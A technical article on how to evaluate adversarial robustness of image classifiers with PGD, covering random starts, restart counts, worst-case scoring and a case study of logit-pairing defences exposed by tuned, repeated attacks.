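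The test takes less computation than five separate attacks because B is one of the runs in C and, if the model is deterministic and the step size is constant, A is the first *n* steps of D. With 10 restarts of 100 steps, the tester needs 2,000 gradient steps per image, plus the predictions for E.

Suppose 1,000 images all had the one-pixel loss and the tester used five restarts and five random guesses. A and D would break none of the images, B about 450, C about 950 and E about 556. The tester would correctly conclude that the original image is a bad place to start, that extra steps from there don't help, and that repetition does.

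Extra steps sometimes do little to strengthen an attack on a real network. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing the attack to 100 steps, without restarts, lowered an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, used 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and measured 52.9% accuracy on a subset of 1,000 images. The standard error for that subset is about 1.6 percentage points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Nobody ran the matching arm D, a single run of 100,000 steps.

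*WITCHcraft* (2019), which randomises PGD's step size as an alternative to restarts that needs less compute, suggests that such a run might do poorly because long deterministic attacks stop exploring. The attack on the one-pixel loss stops exploring in this way.

But a longer run can also work better than more restarts. Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, attacked three adversarially trained ImageNet networks with different numbers of restarts and steps. On a ResNet-152, ten restarts of 100 steps reduced accuracy to 39.37%, while one run of 1,000 steps, the same total number, reduced it to 37.41%. The single long run also reduced accuracy further on the other two networks, by 1.1 and 0.5 points. All these runs started at random points, so none is strictly an arm D, but the results suggest that the 100-step runs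 stopped too early. Without a long run for comparison, a tester could easily conclude that the attack needed more restarts instead.

### What the 2019 guide recommends

Carlini and colleagues ask for less than the five arms. They recommend starting the search at a random offset from the input at least once, to verify that this doesn't change the results significantly. They add that at least 10 random starting points have proved effective, but they don't name the work behind that number. Recent evaluations often use fewer. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses three restarts, and *MemLoss* (2025) uses five in one of its attacks.

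The guide also advises against running several nearly identical attacks, such as PGD and the basic iterative method, which amount to B and A. The second attack does add little evidence of robustness, but the similarity helps in finding out why an attack failed, because only the start can explain a difference in the results.

The guide treats random noise as a separate test, which corresponds to arm E. Its checklist suggests 10,000 or more random perturbations per image, and a later passage suggests a few hundred thousand for about a hundred images. The gradient attack should succeed more often than the noise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that if gradient attacks find no adversarial example for an image, sampling 100,000 or more random points should not find one either. The tester can therefore save time by running E only on images that A failed to break.

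*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) similarly tried 100,000 random points around each image that PGD had failed to break. It found no adversarial examples and counted this as evidence against gradient masking, but the evidence is weak. If adversarial examples filled 1/100,000 of the box, 100,000 random points would still miss them all 37% of the time. In a box with 3,072 dimensions, they could fill far less than that and still be easy to reach with a good gradient. Arm E is therefore informative mainly when it finds an adversarial example.

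### Drawing the random start

With the usual uniform start, the average square of each pixel value's change is ε²/3, so for *d* pixel values the Euclidean distance from the original image is about

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{d}{3}} = \frac{8}{255}\sqrt{\frac{3072}{3}} \approx 1.0$$

for a CIFAR-10 image with values between 0 and 1. The corners of the box are about 1.7 away. With so many pixel values, large and small draws balance out, and the distance varies by only about 1% from one start to the next. In this sense a uniform start practically never lands close to the original image.

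The distance is spread over thousands of pixel values, though, so the start moves very little in any one direction. FGSM moves the image about 1.7 in a single direction, while a uniform start typically moves it about 0.02 along that direction, forwards or backwards. A uniform start can escape a small misleading region that surrounds the image on all sides, but it may well land inside a misleading band that is narrow in one direction and wide in all the others.

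The attack can also use part of the perturbation budget for an initial step with random signs, as in R+FGSM. If this step uses half the budget, the random starting point is about 0.87 from the original image.

The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (FAB) uses a third rule for choosing starting points. Its first run starts at the original image. Later runs start on a sphere around that image with a radius of half the budget. Once a run finds an adversarial example, the next ones start at half that example's distance instead. In the ℓ∞ norm, the half-budget "sphere" is the surface of a box half as wide as the full one. Because these starts never fall in the outer half of the budget's range, a uniform start is a better default for this test.

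FAB with several restarts also combines a zero start with random ones. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) does the same with PGD. For each input, it takes one run from the original point, nine from random points and the result of a one-step attack, and keeps the most damaging perturbation. Pooling results this way helps build a strong attack, since the best of several runs is at least as good as any one of them. But to find out why an attack failed, the tester needs the separate results.

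In Kim's Torchattacks guide, the formula for PGD includes the random start, but the example code turns it off, so anyone who copies the example runs arm A under the name PGD.

### Keeping every point within the limits

The random starting point and every later point must stay within the perturbation budget and the valid pixel range. A perturbed image that breaks either limit is not an adversarial example under the stated threat model, even if the model misclassifies it.

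An easy mistake is to measure the budget from the random start instead of the original image. With a budget of 8, a pixel value of 100 could start at 108 and then rise to 116, twice the permitted change. Arms B and C would then beat A because they had a larger budget, but the result would look like evidence of a misleading gradient. The `limit` function in the pseudocode prevents this by always measuring from the original image, `x`.

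The random start must also stay within the valid pixel range. Lowering a pixel value of 3 by 8 gives −5, which is outside that range, so the code sets it to 0. This brings the start closer to the original for images with large areas of pure black or white, such as MNIST digits, because half the random changes to a black pixel are negative and leave it at 0.

Kim warns that images should be on a scale from 0 to 1 when they enter the attack, with any further normalisation inside the model. If a tester divides the pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25 before the attack, a change of 8/255 on the new scale is only 2/255 in the original image. Every arm of the test then uses a quarter of the intended budget, and the model looks more robust than it is.

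### Scoring by image, not by run

Let $c_{i,r}$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $i$ correctly after run $r$, and 0 if the run breaks it. For $N$ images and $R$ runs, there are two obvious ways to calculate robust accuracy:

$$\text{worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{r}\, c_{i,r} \qquad\qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} c_{i,r}$$

The worst-case score counts an image as broken if any run succeeds, even if the other nineteen fail. This is the right score for arm C because an attacker needs only one adversarial example.

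Averaging robust accuracy over runs hides the effect of restarts. If a model classifies 1,000 images correctly, 500 of them have no adversarial examples, and each run has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of the other 500, then a run breaks about 50 images. The average robust accuracy is therefore about 95%, however many runs are averaged. Worst-case scoring counts an image as broken if any run breaks it. A vulnerable image survives twenty runs with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the attack breaks about 439 images and robust accuracy falls to about 56%, close to the true value of 50%.

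The average over the runs in C is still useful as an estimate of what a single random start achieves, and it is more precise than any one run. A tester can therefore use it as the figure for B. The gap between this average and the worst-case score then measures the benefit of repetition.

A less obvious error is to report only the most successful run. In the example, the best of twenty runs would break a little over 60 images, for a robust accuracy of about 94%. Carlini and colleagues warn against this and ask for the worst result on each input. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) attacks the observations of software agents moving across a grid. It runs PGD from five random starts and reports the agents' lowest success rate among the five runs. If one episode fails only under the second start and another only under the fourth, no single run's rate includes both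 failures.

A tester who only wants to know which model is more robust may be able to use an average over runs or a single restart, but measuring robust accuracy requires the worst case over several restarts. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models with two kinds of attention mechanism. It first averaged attack success over several runs and later attacked each input from three random starts. The second method raised the success rates but left the comparison between the two kinds of model unchanged. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, the ranking of 20 image encoders was almost the same with one restart as with five.

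Worst-case scoring assumes the model gives the same output for the same input. For a model with built-in noise, *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) used a fixed set of noise vectors for each attack, because repeated predictions with new noise each time would lower the measured accuracy by chance.

### What to record

For each image and run, the tester should save whether the attack succeeded, the step at which it first succeeded, the final loss and the random seed. Success at step zero means that the random start alone fooled the model, without any gradient steps. The share of successful runs for an image estimates its per-restart success probability, *p*. Many implementations skip an image in later runs once one has succeeded, which saves time but makes this estimate impossible.

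Final losses help explain the failures. If all runs on an image end at nearly the same loss, as in the networks of Mądry and colleagues, a few more restarts are unlikely to change much. If the losses vary widely, the result depends on the starting point. Mosbach and colleagues plotted histograms of the final loss over 10,000 restarts for individual MNIST images and marked ln 10, the loss above which the model must be wrong. For some images, only runs from a good starting point exceeded that loss.

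It also helps to list the images that only some starts break and to compare the arms image by image. In *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), a seven-step PGD attack reduced an adversarially robust network's accuracy to 43.2% with a random start and 43.27% with a zero start. That 0.07-point gap is hardly evidence for the paper's conclusion that PGD benefits from a random start. But even equal totals wouldn't show that the start is irrelevant. Two arms could each break 500 images and have only 300 in common, so the start would have decided the outcome for 400 images.

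### Reading the results

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| B breaks far more images than A | The gradient at or near the original image is zero or misleading | Measure the gradient's size at the image to see which; do not rely on zero starts |
| A breaks more images than B | The runs are too short to cross the box from a random point | Increase the number of steps and repeat |
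| C breaks far more than B, and D stays near A | Success depends on the starting point, and more steps do not free a stuck run | Add restarts until they stop helping |
| C and D both break far more than A | The shorter runs had not converged | Return to tuning |
| E breaks images that A misses | The gradient leads away from examples common enough for guessing to find | See whether C breaks them too; if not, try a gradient-free attack |
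| All arms give similar results, and many images survive | The starting point does not explain the failures | Try a different loss or a different kind of attack |

Several patterns can occur together, as they do on the one-pixel loss. There is no fixed threshold for "far more". *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* says that attacking each input several times from random starts can raise the success rate by 10% or more, and presents this as normal, so a difference of a few points between B and C is unremarkable. A useful baseline is to run the same five arms on an undefended model of the same design, with a budget small enough that the attacks fail on some images.

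The last row is the easiest to misread. *MemLoss* varied the number of steps and the number of restarts separately, found only small drops in robust accuracy, and offered this as a check against gradient masking. This is evidence against masking that a new start or a longer run could escape, but some masking extends across much of the box. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) attacked a set of defences with 100 restarts of 400 steps each. This gave lower robustness estimates than ordinary 40-step PGD for all but one defence, but the estimates were still far too high compared with those from the paper's own attack.

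## How many restarts are enough

The number of restarts a tester needs depends on *p*, the probability that a single restart succeeds on a given vulnerable image. Five restarts find about 97% of vulnerable images if *p* is one half for all of them, but only about 5% if *p* is 1 in 100. The tester doesn't know *p* in advance, and it differs from image to image.

### Expected robust accuracy after R restarts

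Suppose the model is deterministic and the tester draws each starting point independently. A single run fails on image $i$ with probability $1 - p_i$, so $R$ runs all fail with probability $(1 - p_i)^R$. With worst-case scoring, averaging this probability over $N$ images that the model classifies correctly before the attack gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{robust accuracy after } R \text{ restarts}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^R$$

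As $R$ grows, every term with $p_i$ above zero shrinks towards zero, and the average approaches the share of images with $p_i = 0$.

Suppose we run an attack on 1,000 correctly classified images. The attack can never break 400 of them (*p* = 0), breaks each of another 300 half the time (*p* = 0.5), and breaks each of the last 300 once in a hundred runs (*p* = 0.01). The table gives the expected number of unbroken images in each group.

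| Restarts | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.01 | Expected robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 150 | 297 | 84.7% |
| 5 | 400 | 9.4 | 285.3 | 69.5% |
| 10 | 400 | 0.3 | 271.3 | 67.2% |
| 100 | 400 | 0 | 109.8 | 51.0% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 40.0% |

Going from one restart to five lowers robust accuracy by 15.2 points, and going from five to ten lowers it by only 2.3 more. Accuracy can still fall another 27 points after that, but a tester who plotted these three results would probably conclude that the attack had converged at about 67%. The curve flattens because the attack has already succeeded on the easy images but on few of the difficult ones.

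Doubling the number of restarts shows that the apparent plateau in robust accuracy is false. Going from 10 to 20 restarts lowers it by 2.6 points, from 20 to 40 by 4.5, and from 40 to 80 by 6.6. These drops would shrink if the attack were converging.

Using the average *p* in place of the individual values makes the forecast far too low. In the example, the average is 0.153, so the forecast after ten restarts would be $(1 - 0.153)^{10} \approx 19\%$ instead of 67.2%. This happens because the easy images raise the average without making the difficult ones easier to attack.

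The same formula describes repeated attempts with language models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied models that try each mathematics problem many times and attackers who try many times to make a model comply with a harmful request. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, *R*. Averaged over many problems, the failure rate often falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to $R^{-b}$ for some constant $b$. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this happens when the density of *p* across problems is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero, because there are then enough very difficult problems to account for most of the remaining failures.

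For example, if $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, $b$ is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly $1/(R+1)$. Ten restarts then leave 9.1% of the vulnerable images unbroken, and 100 leave 1%. With $b = 0.5$, halving the number of unbroken vulnerable images takes about four times as many restarts. The same arithmetic applies to PGD, but the values of $b$ may differ because these results concern language models.

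Schaeffer and colleagues also fit a distribution to the success rates from a modest number of attempts and use it to predict the results of many more attempts. In their tests on synthetic data, the error was about a tenth of that from extrapolating the curve directly. A tester could try something similar with restarts, but the fit cannot identify which unbroken images have *p* = 0. After ten restarts in the example, an average of 671.6 images remain, all with the same record of ten failures. Of these, 400 will never break and 271.6 will break eventually.

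### What zero successes show about one image

If all $R$ runs fail on an image, *p* is probably not large. To find the 95% upper limit, one looks for the value of *p* at which $R$ straight failures would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1 - p_{\max})^R = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/R}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. It warns against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless, and the same caution applies to an image that survives a few restarts.

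Ten failures give an upper limit of about 0.26, so the attack might still succeed on that image a quarter of the time. The limit is about 0.03 after 100 failures and 0.003 after 1,000. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* uses three restarts, which give a limit of 0.63 if all three fail.

Carter and Woolson also turn the formula round to plan the size of a trial. For a tester who wants a 95% chance of breaking an image with a given *p*, it becomes

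$$R = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

With *p* = 0.5, four or five restarts are enough. With *p* = 0.01, the tester needs about 298, and with *p* = 0.001 almost 3,000. The ten starts that Carlini and colleagues recommend have less than a 10% chance of breaking an image with *p* = 0.01.

The limit applies to one image chosen before the attack. Across a whole test set, ten restarts will miss, on average, at most 5% of the images with a *p* of 0.26 or more. But the share of surviving images with a *p* below 0.26 can be far less than 95%. If *p* is 0.3 for all 1,000 images in a test, for example, about 28 will survive ten restarts by luck, and none of them will have a *p* below 0.26.

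### Why p = 0 does not mean that an image is safe

Even if a tester could prove that *p* is exactly zero, this would show only that one attack, with one set of settings, never succeeds from a random start. An adversarial example may still exist in a part of the box that no run reaches. On the one-pixel loss, for instance, *p* is zero or 0.45, depending on how far from the image the random starts may fall.

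*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* reports a more extreme case. On a published CIFAR-10 defence with a budget of 8/255, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left a robust accuracy of 90.2%, with a step size of either a tenth or half of the budget. Dividing the network's scores by a million doesn't change its predicted labels, but it stops the softmax probabilities from saturating. After this change, the same attack reduced robust accuracy to 12.9% with the smaller steps and 2.5% with the larger ones. FAB, the paper's own attack, reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling. When the gradient is rounded to zero, restarting PGD amounts to random guessing.

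A better attack can also reduce the number of restarts needed when *p* is small but not zero. The PDPGD attack, like FAB, looks for the smallest successful perturbation. *PDPGD* (2021) reports that the attack's ℓ∞ version with one restart outperformed FAB with 100 restarts on two MNIST networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. With ten restarts, it outperformed FAB with 100 on all the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models in the paper.

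### Dividing a fixed budget

The main cost of a PGD test is the number of gradient computations:

$$\text{cost} = \text{images} \times \text{steps per run} \times \text{restarts}$$

Attacking 1,000 images with 100 steps and ten restarts requires a million gradients. Other attacks may need more computation per step. FAB, for example, needs three passes through the network where PGD needs two, so the FAB paper gave PGD 1.5 times as many steps to keep the comparison fair.

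The easiest way to save runs is to drop each image as soon as a run breaks it, since further runs can't change its score. In the example, this reduces the total for 100 restarts from 100,000 runs to about 59,600. The total can't fall much further because 40,000 of the 59,600 runs are on the 400 images that never break.

The order of the runs matters if the budget may run out. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) studies how to solve as many problems as possible with a fixed total number of attempts by a language model. It proves that, for a large pool of problems whose difficulty is unknown, the best plan is to cycle through the unsolved problems, making one attempt at each. Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the problem is difficult, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed on a problem with fewer failures.

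For an attack, this means running the first restart on every image, the second on every image that survived, and so on. If the attack instead kept restarting on one image until it broke, it would get stuck in the example after breaking 1.5 images on average, because four images in ten never break.

Dividing the budget between steps and restarts is harder because *p* depends on the number of steps. Write $p(n)$ for the success probability of an $n$-step run on some image. A tester who can afford $2n$ steps can make one long run or two short ones, and the long run is better if

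$$p(2n) > 1 - \big(1 - p(n)\big)^2 = 2p(n) - p(n)^2$$

If $p(n)$ is 0.01, the long run must succeed with probability above 0.0199, so doubling the steps must almost double *p*. A run that has stopped at a poor local maximum gains nothing from more steps, so restarts are the better use of the budget. But if the short run ends while the loss is still rising, $p(n)$ may be close to zero, and the extra steps can raise it many times over. That may be why one run of 1,000 steps beat ten runs of 100 on all three of the networks that Zoran and colleagues attacked.

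The number of images is the third factor in how much computation the test needs, and testers often cut restarts when they should cut images. Suppose a tester can do about 10,000 runs in the example. Ten restarts on all 1,000 images give an expected result of 67.2% with a standard error of about 1.5 points. A hundred restarts on a random 100 images give 51.0% with a standard error of about 5 points. The test on more images is more precise, but its result is much further from the 40% that the attack can eventually reach. On MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues prioritised restarts, running thousands of them on 1,000 randomly drawn test images.

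Combining the two is more efficient. The tester can run ten restarts on all 1,000 images, pick 200 of the roughly 672 survivors at random, and run another 300 restarts on only those. In the example, about 38% of the sample would break. Applying that rate to all the survivors gives an estimated robust accuracy of 41.3%, with a standard error of a little over 2 points. The 300 extra restarts take about 30% as much compute on the sample as they would on all the survivors. The sample has to be random because results from a hand-picked one can't be reliably applied to the rest.

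### Do restarts matter once PGD takes many steps?

Several papers report that random starts make little difference to a long PGD attack. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) reports very little effect on multi-step PGD, especially with many steps. Wang and Zhang compared attacks with and without a random start on six CIFAR-10 networks. Two had zero robust accuracy under seven-step PGD either way. On the other four, the random start weakened the seven-step attack by 1.6 to 2.7 points.

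Those runs may have been too short. Seven steps of two pixel levels cover 14 levels, but crossing the box takes 16. Wang and Zhang's results for longer attacks always use a random start, so they show the effect of adding steps but not the effect of the start. Their claim also concerns one random start against none, so it doesn't address whether 100 restarts find more adversarial examples than one restart does.

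Other papers varied the number of restarts. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) ran 40-step PGD with up to 20 restarts, which lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.2 points compared with five. *Self-Progressing Robust Training* (2020) tried between one and ten random starts with 20 steps each and found that more starts lowered robust accuracy slightly without changing the ranking of the methods. Zoran and colleagues used up to 100 restarts on their ImageNet networks and described all the networks as quite robust to multiple restarts.

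*WITCHcraft* proposes to do without restarts and put the randomness into the steps. At every step, the attack multiplies the sign of each gradient component by its own random number, drawn uniformly between zero and twice the usual step size. The average step is as long as in ordinary PGD, but different pixels move by different amounts, so the attack is less likely to bounce between the same two points. It still begins at a random point. *WITCHcraft* tested it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.031:

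| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 47.04% |
| WITCHcraft, 20 steps | 20 | 45.92% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 45.29% |
| WITCHcraft, 100 steps | 100 | 45.20% |
| PGD, 20 steps with 10 restarts | up to 200 | 45.21% |

With 20 steps, WITCHcraft's random step sizes lower robust accuracy by 1.1 points without extra computation. With 100 steps, WITCHcraft matches ten restarts of 20-step PGD using about half the computation. But ordinary PGD with 100 steps comes within 0.1 points of both, so on this network a longer run alone gives most of the improvement. WITCHcraft does better on an adversarially trained MNIST network, where it lowers robust accuracy to 91.68% in 100 steps, compared with 91.91% for PGD in 500 steps.

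Random step sizes therefore improve a single run with little extra computation. The evidence that they can replace restarts in a test for misleading gradients is weaker, because both networks had been trained on PGD examples and the starting point is not known to matter much for either. A WITCHcraft run may also have only a small chance of success on a given image, in which case the tester has to repeat it like any other run.

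The reason to use many restarts is that short tests can hardly detect images with a small *p*. The 0.2-point drop in accuracy in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* is what we would expect if a tenth of the test images had a *p* of about 0.0013. Breaking each of those with 95% probability would take about 2,300 restarts. Nothing suggests that the model has such images, but 20 restarts can't rule them out, and the paper warns that many more steps or restarts might lower the accuracy further.

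Such images exist on some models. Mosbach and colleagues needed up to 10,000 restarts to expose the weakness of some defended MNIST networks. The gain from more restarts can also depend on the norm. In the FAB paper's tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, going from 10 to 100 restarts lowered FAB's average robust accuracy by 0.7 points under the ℓ∞ norm and by 3.8 points under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes.

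The reports of small gains are probably right about the models they tested, most of which were trained for robustness. They are a poor guide to a new defence, whose loss surface nobody has examined yet. Stable rankings are not much reassurance either. Suppose a second model has a true robust accuracy of 50%, and its vulnerable images all have *p* = 0.5. After ten restarts its measured robust accuracy would be about 50%, below the 67% of the model in the example. After 1,000 restarts it would still be 50%, but the model in the example would have fallen to 40%.

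### When to stop

No fixed number of restarts suits every model, but a tester can use the following rule.

1. Increase the number of steps until doubling it no longer lowers robust accuracy noticeably. Keep that number for every restart.
2. Choose the smallest *p* worth detecting and divide 3 by it. This is the minimum number of restarts. For *p* = 0.01, it is 300.
3. Run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on restarts in total, dropping broken images. When the full set becomes too expensive, continue on a random sample of the survivors.
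4. Stop once the total has passed the minimum and the latest doubling has lowered robust accuracy by less than half a point.

In the example, the total first passes 300 at 512 restarts. Doubling from 256 to 512 restarts lowered robust accuracy from 42.3% to 40.2%, so the tester continues. Doubling again to 1,024 lowers it by only 0.2 points, so the tester stops and reports 40.0%. Without the minimum, a tester with a looser threshold of 2.5 points would have stopped at 16 restarts and reported 65.5%.

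The rule can still fail when *p* is far below the chosen value. If the 300 difficult images had a *p* of 1 in 100,000, the tester would stop at 512 restarts with a robust accuracy of about 70%. The tester should therefore report the number of steps and restarts, the smallest *p* the test was designed to detect, and how much robust accuracy fell when the restarts were last doubled. If the budget runs out before the rule is satisfied, readers can see from that last drop that robust accuracy was still falling.

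## What restarts revealed about logit pairing and adversarial training

The logit pairing study by Mosbach and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that restarts can expose a weak defence. With tuned PGD, one run per image reduced a defended MNIST network's robust accuracy to 39%, and 10,000 restarts reduced it to 5%. The same restarts lowered an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by less than five percentage points.

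### Three defences that act on the scores

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed three defences. Each adds a penalty to the training loss based on the network's logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen, unmodified training images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of an image and an adversarial version of it.

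If $f(x)$ is the list of logits for image $x$, both kinds of pairing add a term of the form

$$\lambda \,\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $x'$ is the other image in the pair. For clean pairing, the two images are independent random draws, so the average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \bar f \,\rVert^2$$

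where $\bar f$ is the average of the logits over all images. Clean pairing therefore pulls every image's logits towards a common average, while squeezing pulls them towards zero. It is no surprise that the two defences behaved alike when Mosbach and colleagues attacked them.

Clean pairing and squeezing take little compute because they need no adversarial examples during training. But neither directly trains the network to be robust. The network can reduce either penalty by scaling down all its logits, which doesn't change any predicted label, so every adversarial example is still misclassified.

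Kannan and colleagues had included clean pairing only as a comparison and were surprised by how well it seemed to work. On MNIST, logit squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. Some of logit squeezing's accuracy came from Gaussian noise that they added to the training images, which on its own raised accuracy under PGD from nearly zero to about 25%. On ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing reached 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone.

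Their attacks were weak by the standards of the previous sections. The MNIST attack used a single random start. The ImageNet attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel by at most 20 levels, while the budget of 16/255 allowed a range 32 levels wide.

### Tuning and restarts on MNIST

Kannan and colleagues had not released any networks with clean pairing or squeezing, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, again with Gaussian noise. They attacked 1,000 random test images with a budget of 76.5 on the 0–255 scale, or 0.3 of the full pixel range. The default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 from one random start. After a grid search, they switched to 200 steps of 50, each about two thirds of the budget, and then ran the tuned attack from 10,000 random starts.

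The table shows robust accuracy in per cent. Among images that survived the single tuned run, the last column gives the share that the restarts then broke.

| MNIST network | Default, one run | Tuned, one run | Tuned, 10,000 restarts | Survivors broken by restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 | 86% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 | 87% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 5% |
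| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 | 5% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6 | 93.8 | 85.7 | 9% |

For logit squeezing, tuning the attack lowered measured robust accuracy by 31.6 points, and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. For clean pairing, the drops were 33.3 and 25.0 points. A tester who tuned the attack carefully but ran it only once would have measured robust accuracies of 39% for logit squeezing and 29% for clean pairing, when the true values are at most 5.0% and 4.1%.

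How much of the effect is attributed to tuning and how much to restarts depends on the order in which Mosbach and colleagues made the changes. They did not report 10,000 restarts with the default settings, which might have produced much of the effect attributed to tuning in the table. They also did not report one very long run with the same total of two million gradient steps per image. They used PGD with a random start throughout, so the results show the value of repeated attempts but not how an attack from the original image would have done.

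Even so, the contrast with adversarial training is hard to dismiss. All the networks faced the same attack with the same number of restarts, and the restarts broke almost nine in ten of the surviving images for the two defences that take little compute, but only one in twenty for adversarial training.

Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope from the model's outputs at random nearby points. A single SPSA run reduced accuracy to 44.8% for clean pairing and 54.1% for logit squeezing, in both cases more than 16 points lower than the default PGD attack had. That gap should make a tester suspicious, because PGD had access to the true gradients. But SPSA did worse than one run of tuned PGD, and anyone who treated it as the final check would have concluded that both defences were about half as good as claimed, when their real robustness was close to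 zero.

### How the final losses varied

Mosbach and colleagues' loss histograms for the network with clean logit pairing help explain why so many restarts were necessary. Each histogram covers 10,000 runs on one image and has a line at −ln(0.1). With ten classes, a loss above this line guarantees a wrong label, because the correct label then has a probability below one tenth.

A run can also succeed with a loss below the line, so the share of runs to the right of the line is a lower bound on the per-restart success probability *p*. The bound can be especially loose for a network with small logits, because all ten probabilities are then close to 0.1 and a wrong answer may have a loss just under the line.

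The histograms differed greatly from image to image. For images where the loss crossed the line only from a good starting point, *p* was probably small, so ten or twenty restarts could easily have failed too.

The study also plotted the loss over flat slices of the box, each spanned by two random directions from the original image. For clean pairing on MNIST, the slices contained many local maxima, which fits the spread of final losses. The plots are weaker evidence than the attack results because two directions show very little of a box with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. The loss can be rough in one slice while an attack still has an easy path elsewhere.

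### CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Tuning accounted for most of the drop on the other two datasets, although the MNIST results might suggest that restarts matter about as much. On those two datasets, Mosbach and colleagues used a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, and replaced a default attack of ten steps of 2/255 with 400 steps of 4/255. They then ran 100 restarts instead of 10,000. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, they used targeted attacks, each of which pushed the image towards a particular wrong label.

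| Network | Default, one run | Tuned, one run | Tuned, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 23.6 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| **Tiny ImageNet** | | | |
| Clean logit pairing | 12.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Logit squeezing | 12.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
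| Adversarial logit pairing, released network | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Adversarial training | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |

On Tiny ImageNet, a single tuned run of the attack reduced accuracy to below 2% for both clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, so restarts were hardly necessary to show that these defenses were weak. On CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing failed even under the default attack.

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked like the most robust network in the study under the default attack. One run of a tuned attack reduced its accuracy to 7.0%, close to the 7.6% for adversarial training. It also classified 81.7% of unmodified images correctly, against 65.7% for adversarial training, so a tester who stopped there could reasonably have preferred it. Restarts then broke about three quarters of its surviving images and about an eighth of those for adversarial training, although both drops look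 small in percentage points (5.3 and 0.9).

When robust accuracy is already low, the share of surviving images that restarts break is a better guide than the drop in percentage points. This share becomes unreliable when very few images are left. On Tiny ImageNet, restarts broke 38% of the surviving images for logit squeezing, but that was only 5 of 13 images.

One hundred restarts are also a weaker test than 10,000, because they have little chance of breaking an image whose *p* is 0.001. The figures for adversarial training on these two datasets could still fall if someone restarted the attack as many times as on MNIST.

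### What remained of adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing was the most prominent of the three defences, and the first published attack on it did not rely on restarts. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) started from the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 sharply reduced the accuracy of a released ImageNet network. They also ran their own version of PGD until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. Under this targeted attack, the network classified only 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced its chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

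Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that the defence sometimes lowered it close to the original image and made it bumpier. PGD needed more steps than on an undefended network, but a longer run was enough for it to succeed. Testers who instead added restarts to the 20-step attack might have missed the defence's weakness.

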